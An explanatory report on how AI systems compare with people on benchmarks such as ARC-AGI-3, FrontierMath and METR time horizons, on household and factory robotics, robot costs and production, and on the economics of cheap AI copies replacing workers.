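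The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, both on ARC Prize's Standard harness. ARC Prize found that a leading model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person does. It had expected models to need many more moves than people even once they could finish the games.

### Two scores for one model

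OpenAI announced a different score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%. Astra got it with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning as well as its notes. The result is genuine, but it isn't comparable with the scores of models that played without that memory.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular claim that Astra scored 99.9% where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

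Earlier models also do much better with more memory. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The two settings gave Sol the same kind of memory as the Provider Adapter harness does. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an almost perfect score for Opus 5, which scored 30.16% under ARC Prize's conditions. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, but if the score is right, a model from July could already play these games about as well as Astra.

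Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points higher than its score on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It keeps the Standard harness because this tests every company's model under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. The other score is more relevant to customers who will use the model with its memory features. Neither score shows how a model would handle a messier problem, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

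### Mathematics at the expert end

Most people, by contrast, couldn't solve any of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier came out in July 2025, and Astra scored 98% in September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so the early score may have been somewhat too low. But that could explain only a small part of the rise from 5% to 98%.

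Models have also overtaken experts on science questions. Experts score 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. Stanford HAI reports that o3 was the first model to beat them, scoring 87.7% in late 2024, about a year after the questions came out. The best score in 2025 was 93%. Margondai and colleagues find that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years.

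Over nearly the same 14 months, AI systems went from solving almost none of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 to solving almost all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems that most mathematicians can't solve, while ARC-AGI-2 contains puzzles that ordinary people often solve in a couple of minutes. Knowing how hard each was for people would not have helped predict which gap would close first.

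### Longer tasks

Exams and puzzles take minutes or hours, but many jobs take days. METR's time horizons, which it measures mainly on software tasks, track how far models have moved towards jobs of that length:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

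METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is the figure Margondai and colleagues cite. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

The newest results are at the limit of what METR can measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its success rate to the time a skilled person needs, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This requires plenty of tasks that are too long for the model. If a test had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, and the estimated horizon could jump by many hours. METR considers measurements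 above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Ord in which a model's 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the fifth that Mineault and colleagues found. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed four times out of five only on tasks of three or four hours. For 99% reliability the horizon is much shorter. With a constant failure rate, it would be:

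16 hours × (ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5) ≈ 14 minutes

METR has also compared horizons across nine benchmark domains and found broadly similar doubling rates. This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to programming, but it doesn't mean that weak areas are catching up. Suppose a model's horizon is 60 minutes in programming and 2 minutes in another kind of work. If both double at the same rate, both improve quickly, but the first remains 30 times the second. The weaker area reaches any given horizon about five doublings later, which is nearly three years if horizons double every seven months and about 20 months if they double every four.

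### Complete freelance projects

Time horizons are harder to apply to work outside programming. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid projects completed by freelancers, such as floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median completion time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

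When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, less than eight months later. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the conditions. The spending limit per project rose from $30 in the first round to $50 in the latest, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each agent in the latest round also had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. The published scores under the new conditions cover only the three newest models, so it is unclear how much an older model would also have improved.

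The Center for AI Safety found that the automation rate was flat or slightly higher on freelance projects that took people longer, whereas it should have been lower if long tasks were harder for AI. Agents could finish some digital art and programming work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and trying out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A model's time horizon in programming is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects it can complete.

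The index leaves much of a freelancer's job untested, because it excludes projects that involve talking to the client and every brief is already written. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that progress on the index should go along with practical usefulness, but that a high score would not mean AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

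Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a newer set of tests, requires agents to work out for themselves what the task involves. In the legal version, they have to identify what a client needs and turn it into a finished product. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the September model, leads with 41.4%. In the tax version, agents must search a client's records for issues the client may have missed. Surge AI reports that the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass requires meeting 95% of the marking criteria. The original GPT-6 Astra scores 36.6% in law, compared with 26.8% for Sonnet 5.5, but only 4.8% in tax. Surge AI is a commercial company reporting on its own tests, but the change in ranking suggests that even two kinds of professional paperwork draw on different strengths.

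### Reading a clock

Tests of basic visual perception use tasks that need almost no knowledge, such as reading an analogue clock, counting how often two lines cross, or finding the piece that matches a shape. One such test, ClockBench, has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. The Decoder reported that at its launch in 2025, people answered 89.1% correctly and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 13.3% correctly. Stanford HAI reported that by March 2026 people scored 90.1% and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 50.6%, so the gap had fallen from 76 percentage points to about 40.

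People and models also make different kinds of mistakes. When people read a clock wrongly, their median error is three minutes, while for models it is between one and three hours. A person typically misjudges a hand's position slightly, whereas a model that mixes up the two hands would read three o'clock as about 12:15.

In a 2025 study described by Stanford HAI, researchers tried to close this gap by training models on 5,000 computer-drawn clock images. The models got better at reading the styles they had trained on, but not at reading photographs of real clocks, or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty comes less from a lack of training data than from how models combine several visual cues in one picture. A much larger and more varied training set might well work better, and the study is only weak evidence against that.

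Models do far better on questions about pictures when they can use knowledge of the subject. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2% in February 2026, within half a point of the best human expert. Someone who understands the subject can often guess what a diagram must show, but can only tell the time on a clock by reading its hands.

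Success on ARC-AGI does not show that models have learned to interpret images, because software can pass them the coloured grids as lists of numbers. Strands Agents says its system completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 without using screenshots. A model can therefore get much better at visual puzzles by reasoning about symbols, without getting better at interpreting images.

Newer models still show the weakness on newer tests, as in the 2026 results from *BabyVision*, *An Exam for Active Observers* and the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*. These tests use different pictures, so their scores don't form a trend, but they do show that the progress on clocks had not spread to every basic visual skill.

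Progress might come from video models rather than language models. Stanford HAI describes a Google DeepMind study of Veo 3, which generates video from a picture and a written request. Across more than 18,000 videos, Veo 3 could trace the edges of objects, simulate floating and solve mazes without being trained for those tasks, and it consistently did better than Veo 2. Programs built for a single task still beat it in most cases. The result suggests that general training on video can teach visual skills that language models have been slow to learn.

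### Using a computer

To use a computer as a person does, an agent has to read the screen, decide what to do and click in the right place. OSWorld tests this with tasks in ordinary programs. Stanford HAI reports that the share of tasks the best agents complete rose from about 12% to 66.3%, compared with about 72% for people.

However, computer use was far from solved. Among the longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, agents still failed many easy ones that needed close attention to the screen.

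The Remote Labor Index shows how this affects practical work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was misshapen and had no surface textures. An AI judge was no better at operating the software. The Center for AI Safety had set the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. Detecting that the bathroom picture didn't come from the 3D model would have required opening the project in a design program and inspecting it.

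### What closes a gap

The gaps that closed did so quickly, and a harder test with a similar aim soon opened another:

| Test | Human score | Best models' progress | A harder test with a similar aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% (experts) | Passed it in about a year | Humanity's Last Exam: under 10% in 2024, 38.3% in 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | Passed it in under a year | ARC-AGI-3: 0.5% at release, 62.7% six months later |
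| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None comparable | 98% in 14 months | FrontierMath Erdős: 2 of 68 problems at the first attempt |
| OSWorld | About 72% | Within six points in about two years | *OSWorld 2.0*: poor results on many easy tasks |
| ClockBench | About 90% | 50.6% by March 2026 | *HumanSightBench*: at most 27.5% on counting |

Designers of new tests pick tasks that current models fail, so a low score on a new test isn't evidence that progress on the old one wasn't real. How quickly scores then rise is more informative. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be a new kind of challenge, yet scores on its Standard harness rose about as fast as scores on ARC-AGI-2 had. If models had only learned the tricks of the earlier puzzles, they should have improved more slowly on ARC-AGI-3's games, which make different demands.

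It is harder to tell whether a gap closed because models became more capable in general or because developers trained for the test. On ARC-AGI-2, systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all passed the human average at about the same time. General progress would produce that pattern, but so would three companies training for the same well-known benchmark. Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are among those developers disclose least about, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right. The ClockBench results look more like the product of uneven effort among developers. In March 2026, the fifteen models on Stanford HAI's chart scored between 8.9% and 50.6%, with the second best at 39.4%, although the leading companies' models were almost tied in general comparisons. Part of the spread is due to the inclusion of older models.

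Disguising the tasks is one way to separate the two explanations. Stanford HAI reports a study that compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves, on planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Of 360 problems of eight kinds, GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA solved 204. When the researchers scrambled the names in the descriptions and left the logic unchanged, LAMA still solved 204, but GPT-5 solved only 152. GPT-5 kept about three quarters of its score, so most of its planning ability didn't depend on familiar words, but a substantial part did. Testing newer models on a disguised version of each older benchmark would show whether they have lost that dependence.

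The clock results don't fit well with the theory that machines learn fastest where data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. A program can draw a million clocks and label each with the correct time, yet models took far longer to read clocks than to pass graduate science exams. Developers may have seen little profit in teaching models to read clocks. But the models trained on drawn clocks failed on photographs, which suggests another reason. Automatically scored practice may help only if what a model learns carries over to the pictures it is later given.

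## Movement and handling objects

A robot that misjudges its grip on a glass may break it, while a user can ask a chatbot that misreads a clock to look again. Robots also have to choose from a wider range of actions. A language model picks each token from a fixed list, but a robot arm has to set the angle of every joint, and an angle can take any value. The right amount of force changes the moment a finger touches something, and it differs between a cardboard box and a bag of crisps. Robots must also act quickly, since a tilting cup spills within a second, whereas a model can spend a minute on an algebra problem. For this reason, Stanford's (2026) rules for BEHAVIOR, its contest for household robots, set a time limit on each action.

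Robot training data is also scarce. Language models train on billions of pages of text, but Stanford HAI points out that each piece of robot data requires either a physical robot doing the task or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) provides 20,000 demonstrations totaling 1,950 hours, which is a large collection for this field but about the number of hours one full-time employee works in a year.

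### From pictures to motor commands

Traditional factory robots avoid most of these difficulties by repeating fixed movements in a fixed setting. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movement. A typical one works in a loop:

1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists take pictures. Part of the network converts each picture into lists of numbers, in the same form as the ones that represent the words of the instruction, such as "fold the shirt".
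2. Sensors in the joints add the current position of the arms.
3. The model processes all of this together and produces a short plan of movement. For two arms with seven joints and a gripper each, and 50 steps to cover the next second, the plan consists of 16 × 50 = 800 numbers. Models from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, start with random numbers and correct them over several rounds until they form a smooth movement.
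4. A simpler and much faster program drives the motors towards each of the 50 positions in turn, and pushes harder when a joint lags behind.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the loop starts again, often before the robot has finished the previous plan.

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet, so it can recognise a shirt before it has ever moved one. People then demonstrate the task by operating the robot remotely. In a common arrangement that the roboticist Benjie Holson describes, the operator moves one copy of the robot by hand while a second copy follows, and repeats the same 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. If aₜ is the operator's movement at time t and âₜ is the model's prediction, the simplest kind of training adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

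Σ (âₜ − aₜ)²

A robot trained only by imitation can fail after a small error, because the error can put it in a position that no operator recorded, where its next movement is likely to be worse. To reduce this problem, developers start the robot from slightly different positions, let it try the task, and add the successful attempts to the training data. In simulation, thousands of robots can practise at once without breaking anything.

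*Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports a large test of whether broad training helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model trained on many tasks, then adapted to each one, with models trained on only one task. In 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

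### What the 12% figure measures

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that robots have a success rate of only 12% on "real household tasks". Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats the figure and gives folding clothing and washing dishes as examples. The figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation, so no physical robot was involved. The tasks are real only in that the designers of BEHAVIOR-1K chose them by surveying people about the chores they want robots to do.

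The 2025 contest used 50 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, such as tidying a room or setting a table, and supplied 200 demonstrations of each. According to Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*, every task has set starting conditions, a list of objects and a clear criterion for success. The winning team's score of 12.4% counts only complete successes. If the task is to put four plates in a cabinet and close the door, a robot that puts away all four but leaves the door open has failed. The team scored 26% with partial credit, which the contest gives for the share of goals a robot achieves.

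Full success is hard partly because the tasks are long. A robot that gets each step right 81% of the time will get through ten steps in a row only 12% of the time. But Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge* reports that the winning model almost solved some tasks and failed all ten trials of others, so 12% is a poor estimate of a robot's chance of finishing any particular task.

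Stanford HAI contrasts this result with RLBench, where the best method succeeds 89.4% of the time, up from about 48% in 2022. It attributes the difference between the two benchmarks to homes being less predictable than laboratories. But both benchmarks are simulations, and RLBench has 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, so the contrast is mainly between short, simple jobs and long, varied ones. The 12% figure dates from late 2025. For 2026, Stanford doubled the number of tasks to 100 and set them in seven simulated homes, four of them new. The winners are due to be announced on 4 November.

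### Results on physical robots

Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks in February 2026. Many of the figures they collected come from the robots' developers, and the trials differed in difficulty:

| Task | Robot or developer | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Amazon's Vulcan and similar systems | Over 99% | About the same |
| Folding napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | About 60% |
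| Sorting packages | Figure | About 95% | A quarter |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | About a fifth on simple items |
| Threading shoelaces | ByteDance | 83% | A fifth |
| Folding jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | A tenth or less |

The napkin robot worked for 24 hours without help and folded more than 850 napkins, or about one every 100 seconds. That rate is hard to reconcile with the claimed speed, because it would mean that a person needs a full minute to fold a napkin. DYNA's commercial results are better evidence of usefulness. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. But towels vary much less than the items in a family's laundry.

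Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, and another DeepMind robot has laced shoes at about a quarter of human speed. No robot has attempted the harder job of connecting the cables inside a computer's case, where space is tight and the robot can't see well. Robots are far from assembling flat-pack furniture of a kind they haven't trained on, and none in the review had cooked a complete pasta dish from scratch.

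Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places. Most demonstrations show a robot doing the job it trained for in the place where it trained. Some of the best evidence of transfer comes from Physical Intelligence, which trained one model on data from about 104 homes. In unfamiliar homes, the model tidied bedrooms nearly as well as a model trained in those homes. A later model folded 50 items it had not seen before in a new home. For the other four household tasks in the review, including cooking and taking out the trash, transfer is essentially untested.

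### Why moving around is easier

A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room and still arrive, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Rivière and Denain give this as one reason navigation has reached commercial service while most handling of objects remains in the laboratory. Simulations of navigation also match reality better than simulations of handling, because a robot that avoids obstacles has no contact forces to manage.

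Robotaxis are the largest example. Stanford HAI, citing California Public Utilities Commission data, reports that Waymo's paid trips in California rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025. Across five US cities, Waymo's roughly 2,500 cars made about 450,000 trips a week, or about 26 per car per day. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided about 11 million driverless rides in 2025, 175% more than in 2024.

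Waymo also compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Through September 2025, its cars were in 94 crashes with a reported injury, compared with an expected 501 for human drivers. The largest gap was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 8 and the estimate for human drivers was 198. These are the company's own figures. The US road safety regulator also collects crash reports, and the monthly number has risen, but raw counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven. The services mostly operate in places with good weather, and staff can help remotely when a car gets stuck.

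Legged robots have improved quickly too. A humanoid robot (one with a human-like body) from the Chinese company Unitree has walked through snow at −47°C for several hours, and some four-legged delivery robots reach 15 km/h. Skild AI's control software adapts when a motor jams or a leg breaks. Simulation works well for practicing balance because a program can easily measure whether a robot stays upright and how far it gets. Cloth is harder to simulate, and it is harder to score how well a simulated shirt is folded.

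A robot that balances well can still be dangerous to stand next to. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Humanoids use powerful motors to correct a stumble, and if they fall anyway, their metal legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. Small robots are less dangerous. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by about eight and doubles how far its body falls, so the fall releases about 16 times as much energy.

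A reader writing as one of the makers of Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, replied that factories already keep many robots in separate work areas. They called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave its area. Brooks doubted that estimate. Separate areas are reasonable in a factory, but they wouldn't work for a robot meant to help an elderly person out of bed.

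### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Brooks's main argument is about hands. When he wrote the essay, Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids largely on video of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks thinks this cannot produce human-like dexterity, for three reasons:

- **People rely on touch.** In an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Video records none of what they sense.
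- **Earlier successes had well-prepared data.** Speech recognition uses methods that telephone engineers developed for keeping the parts of a sound that listeners need. Image recognition borrowed part of its design from the visual systems of animals, and language models depend on writing. People have no comparable technology for recording touch, sending it elsewhere and replaying it.
- **Robots may be learning the wrong thing.** Most training teaches a robot which movement to make in response to what it senses now. People often seem to follow a plan, such as finding the keys in a bag by feel, and use touch to adjust it.

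He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told journalists that useful humanoids were a "few-years-away problem".

One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or a nursing home needs. Another reader pointed out that sceptics once expected language models to fail because the models had no experience of the things words refer to, but conceded that nobody has an internet's worth of recorded hand movements. A third suggested using other sensors, such as ultrasound. Brooks said he had no objection, since he was arguing against relying on ordinary cameras alone.

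His second reason is the least convincing. Since 2020 many image models have dropped most of the animal-inspired design and learned equally well when given more data. With enough data, robot developers might not need to prepare it so carefully, though they would still have to record the information the task requires.

Brooks had cited Holson's "robot Olympics", a list of tasks that any eight-year-old can do, as evidence of how far robots have to go. Physical Intelligence has since attempted some of these tasks and succeeded about 52% of the time on average, using less than nine hours of extra data for most tasks. One robot unlocked a door with a key, which Holson calls "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing".

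Cameras can therefore replace touch in more tasks than Brooks's essay suggests. But the robot turned the key without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that lock. These results also don't show that video of people is enough to train robots, because the company trains mainly on demonstrations in which people operate the robots.

A claim by CATL, a Chinese battery maker, challenges Brooks's ten-year forecast more directly. The company says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. If that is accurate and the robots earn more than they cost, he was proved wrong about minimal dexterity within months. The claim covers one task in one kind of factory, so it doesn't contradict his wider view that human-like dexterity is decades away.

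### Moravec's generations of robots

Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power came up earlier, also forecast how robots would develop. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he described four generations of general-purpose robots and compared their intelligence with that of different animals:

| Generation | Expected by | Main new ability | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | Doing many kinds of chores by following programs | Robot vacuums and mowers are common, but each does one job |
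| Mouse | 2020 | Learning from success and failure | Works in simulation and on some physical tasks |
| Monkey | 2030 | Imagining the results of an action before trying it | Early research with models that generate video |
| Human | 2040 | Reasoning and language | Language models are far ahead of robot bodies |

Language models can reason about cleaning a messy kitchen, but robots still struggle to do it. Moravec expected the opposite order, with robots mastering practical chores first and abstract reasoning last, much as animals did. Developers now connect language models to robots, as Figure has done with OpenAI's models to help its robots keep track of their progress through a task.

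Moravec's first generation of robots is the most overdue. A robot that could do varied chores in any home would have met his description, but nobody was selling a reliable one 16 years after his date. His computing forecast was close to correct, though. Robots in 2026 have much more computing power than he thought a lizard-level machine would need, so a shortage of computing can't explain the delay. Limitations in hands, touch and training data are more likely causes.

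### What an hour of robot work costs

Once a developer has trained a good robot model, it can copy the weights to every robot at almost no cost, but someone still has to build and maintain each body. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put the price of a humanoid at about $100,000. Unitree's R1 now starts at $4,900, the Norwegian company 1X offers a household robot for about $20,000, and Figure's robot costs about $130,000.

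To find the cost of an hour of operation, let P be the price, L the lifetime in years, M the yearly cost of maintenance and H the hours of use per year:

cost per hour of operation = (P ÷ L + M) ÷ H

A $100,000 robot would cost about $7.20 an hour if it lasted three years, needed maintenance costing 10% of its price each year, and worked 20 hours a day for 300 days a year. That is $33,333 a year for the robot plus $10,000 for maintenance, divided by 6,000 hours. Electricity would add only a few cents an hour. The assumed lifetime is especially uncertain because few humanoids have worked for long.

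If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, as Figure's did with packages, it needs four hours to do what a person does in one. Its hourly cost, in the earlier sense of cost per hour of human work, is therefore about $29. Other prices and hours of use give very different results:

| Price | Hours of use per year | Cost per hour of operation | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6,000 | $7.20 | $29 |
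| $100,000 | 1,364 | $32 | $127 |
| $25,000 | 6,000 | $1.80 | $7.20 |
| $11,000 | 6,000 | $0.80 | $3.20 |

The second row uses a real robot's working hours. Figure 02 spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and ran for about 1,250 hours, which is equivalent to 1,364 hours a year. It loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. At 1,364 hours a year, even a robot that worked as fast as a person would cost $32 an hour. None of the cost figures include supervision, failed attempts or damage.

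The lower prices come from two views of how far costs could fall. Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar panels. Ten doublings from about 10,000 humanoids a year would bring production to 10 million and the cost to about $11,000. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is less optimistic. He argues that machines can't shrink as computer chips did because they have to be big and strong enough to move real loads. He thinks the price might eventually fall by a factor of four, which would bring a $100,000 robot down to $25,000.

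### How fast factories could build them

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers on its chips in late 2025. In that whole year, the world's factories made about 16,000 humanoids, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, another Epoch AI report:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
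|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière think the rate is probably misleading, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Manufacturers' ambitions are also a poor guide. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility has a factory that can build more than 10,000 robots a year and that Figure saw a path to 100,000 robots by 2029. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), citing a prospectus from their competitor Unitree, reports that the two companies each shipped about 150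 in a year.

Denain and Rivière therefore ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. One guide is past emergencies, such as the Second World War, when US fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

Manufacturers could open a new factory in six to nine months in China but would usually need more than two years in Western countries. Converting a car plant can take less than a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants.

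The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, if no one else bought any. Robots with more dexterous hands could need at least three times as many. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, since reducers don't require the extreme precision of computer chips.

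They imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027, and think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. With the working hours and speed assumed above, each robot would do 1,500 hours of human work a year, about three quarters of a full-time job. A year's production of 10 million would then add the equivalent of 7.5 million workers, compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

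These forecasts assume that people run the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that growth could eventually be far faster once robots build the factories and the next robots, with the amount of physical labour perhaps doubling in days. It predicts a slower start, with AI directing human workers. Denain and Rivière agree that robots building robots would matter a great deal, but they leave it out of their estimates because it would begin only after factories had produced many capable robots.

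## What many cheap copies can do while some tasks stay human

Cheap copies would matter most if each one could do a whole job. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) worked out what would then happen to wages. He imagined that scientists learn to make uploads, which are human brains scanned and run as software, before anyone can program an equally capable AI. A copy of a skilled upload could start work immediately, with no childhood or schooling.

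### When a copy can do the whole job

Hanson follows the decisions of one upload, a contract lawyer:

1. She has a minimum income in mind, below which she thinks a copy's life wouldn't be worth living.
2. Someone offers to lend a new copy the money for its hardware. If the copy can expect to earn more than the minimum after repaying the loan, she agrees to make it.
3. She faces the same choice again, and so do her copies. The number of contract lawyers grows and their wages fall.
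4. Copying stops when the wage is close to the lowest that any such upload will accept.

A few willing uploads are enough to lower wages, provided they can't agree to keep them high. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large share of the new lawyers are copies of one person.

An AI model needn't have a minimum income, but its owner will want to cover the cost of running it. Gizmodo quotes a later version of Hanson's rule that applies more directly to AI. If people can build plenty of hardware quickly, the wage for each type of job falls to:

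wage = h + F/N + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running one copy's hardware, F is the cost of training for the job, N is the number of trained copies, and e is whatever extra it takes to get two rivals to compete. Like the cost of training a model, F matters little when enough copies share it, but work in small specialities would stay more expensive. If training for a job costs $10 million and only 100 copies do that job, for 5,000 hours each, training adds $20 an hour.

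According to an Econlib post restating the argument, its most important assumption is that machines are cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for workers. Hanson expected early exceptions to this. He thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers' because early uploads would lack an ordinary body.

The argument also depends on competition. A company that owned the only capable model could charge almost as much as a human worker costs. In a mailing-list discussion, Hanson accepted that intellectual property could keep wages above the cost of hardware and energy, but expected the excess to shrink as competitors found substitutes. The four-month lag of open-weight models suggests this could happen quickly. Laws against copying or a shortage of chips could keep wages high for longer.

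Another participant objected that uploads would also buy things, which should increase the demand for labour. Hanson replied that he got the same result when he included this effect. He also expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares in the growing economy could stop working and still get richer, even if wages were low. People with only their labour to sell would depend on taxes and transfers.

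### The limit set by the remaining work

Suppose instead that AI takes over a share s of a project at almost no cost in time or money, and people need as long as before for the rest. A project that took 100 hours now takes 100 × (1 − s), so the work goes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the AI does its share k times as fast as people did, the project speeds up by a factor of:

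1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

| Share AI takes over (s) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 20 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 100 |

If the work divides easily, twice as many copies can do the AI's share twice as fast. This speeds up the whole project by only 5% when AI does half of it, but by more than 80% when AI does 99%. Extra copies therefore help little until AI can do nearly all of the work. Automating the last tasks also helps far more than automating the first, since going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the project's overall speedup tenfold.

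The limit is lower if using AI creates new work for people. If AI takes over 90 of the 100 hours but people spend 10 hours checking its output, they work 20 hours in total, including the 10 that AI didn't take over, and the limit falls from 10 to 5.

### Tasks that depend on one another

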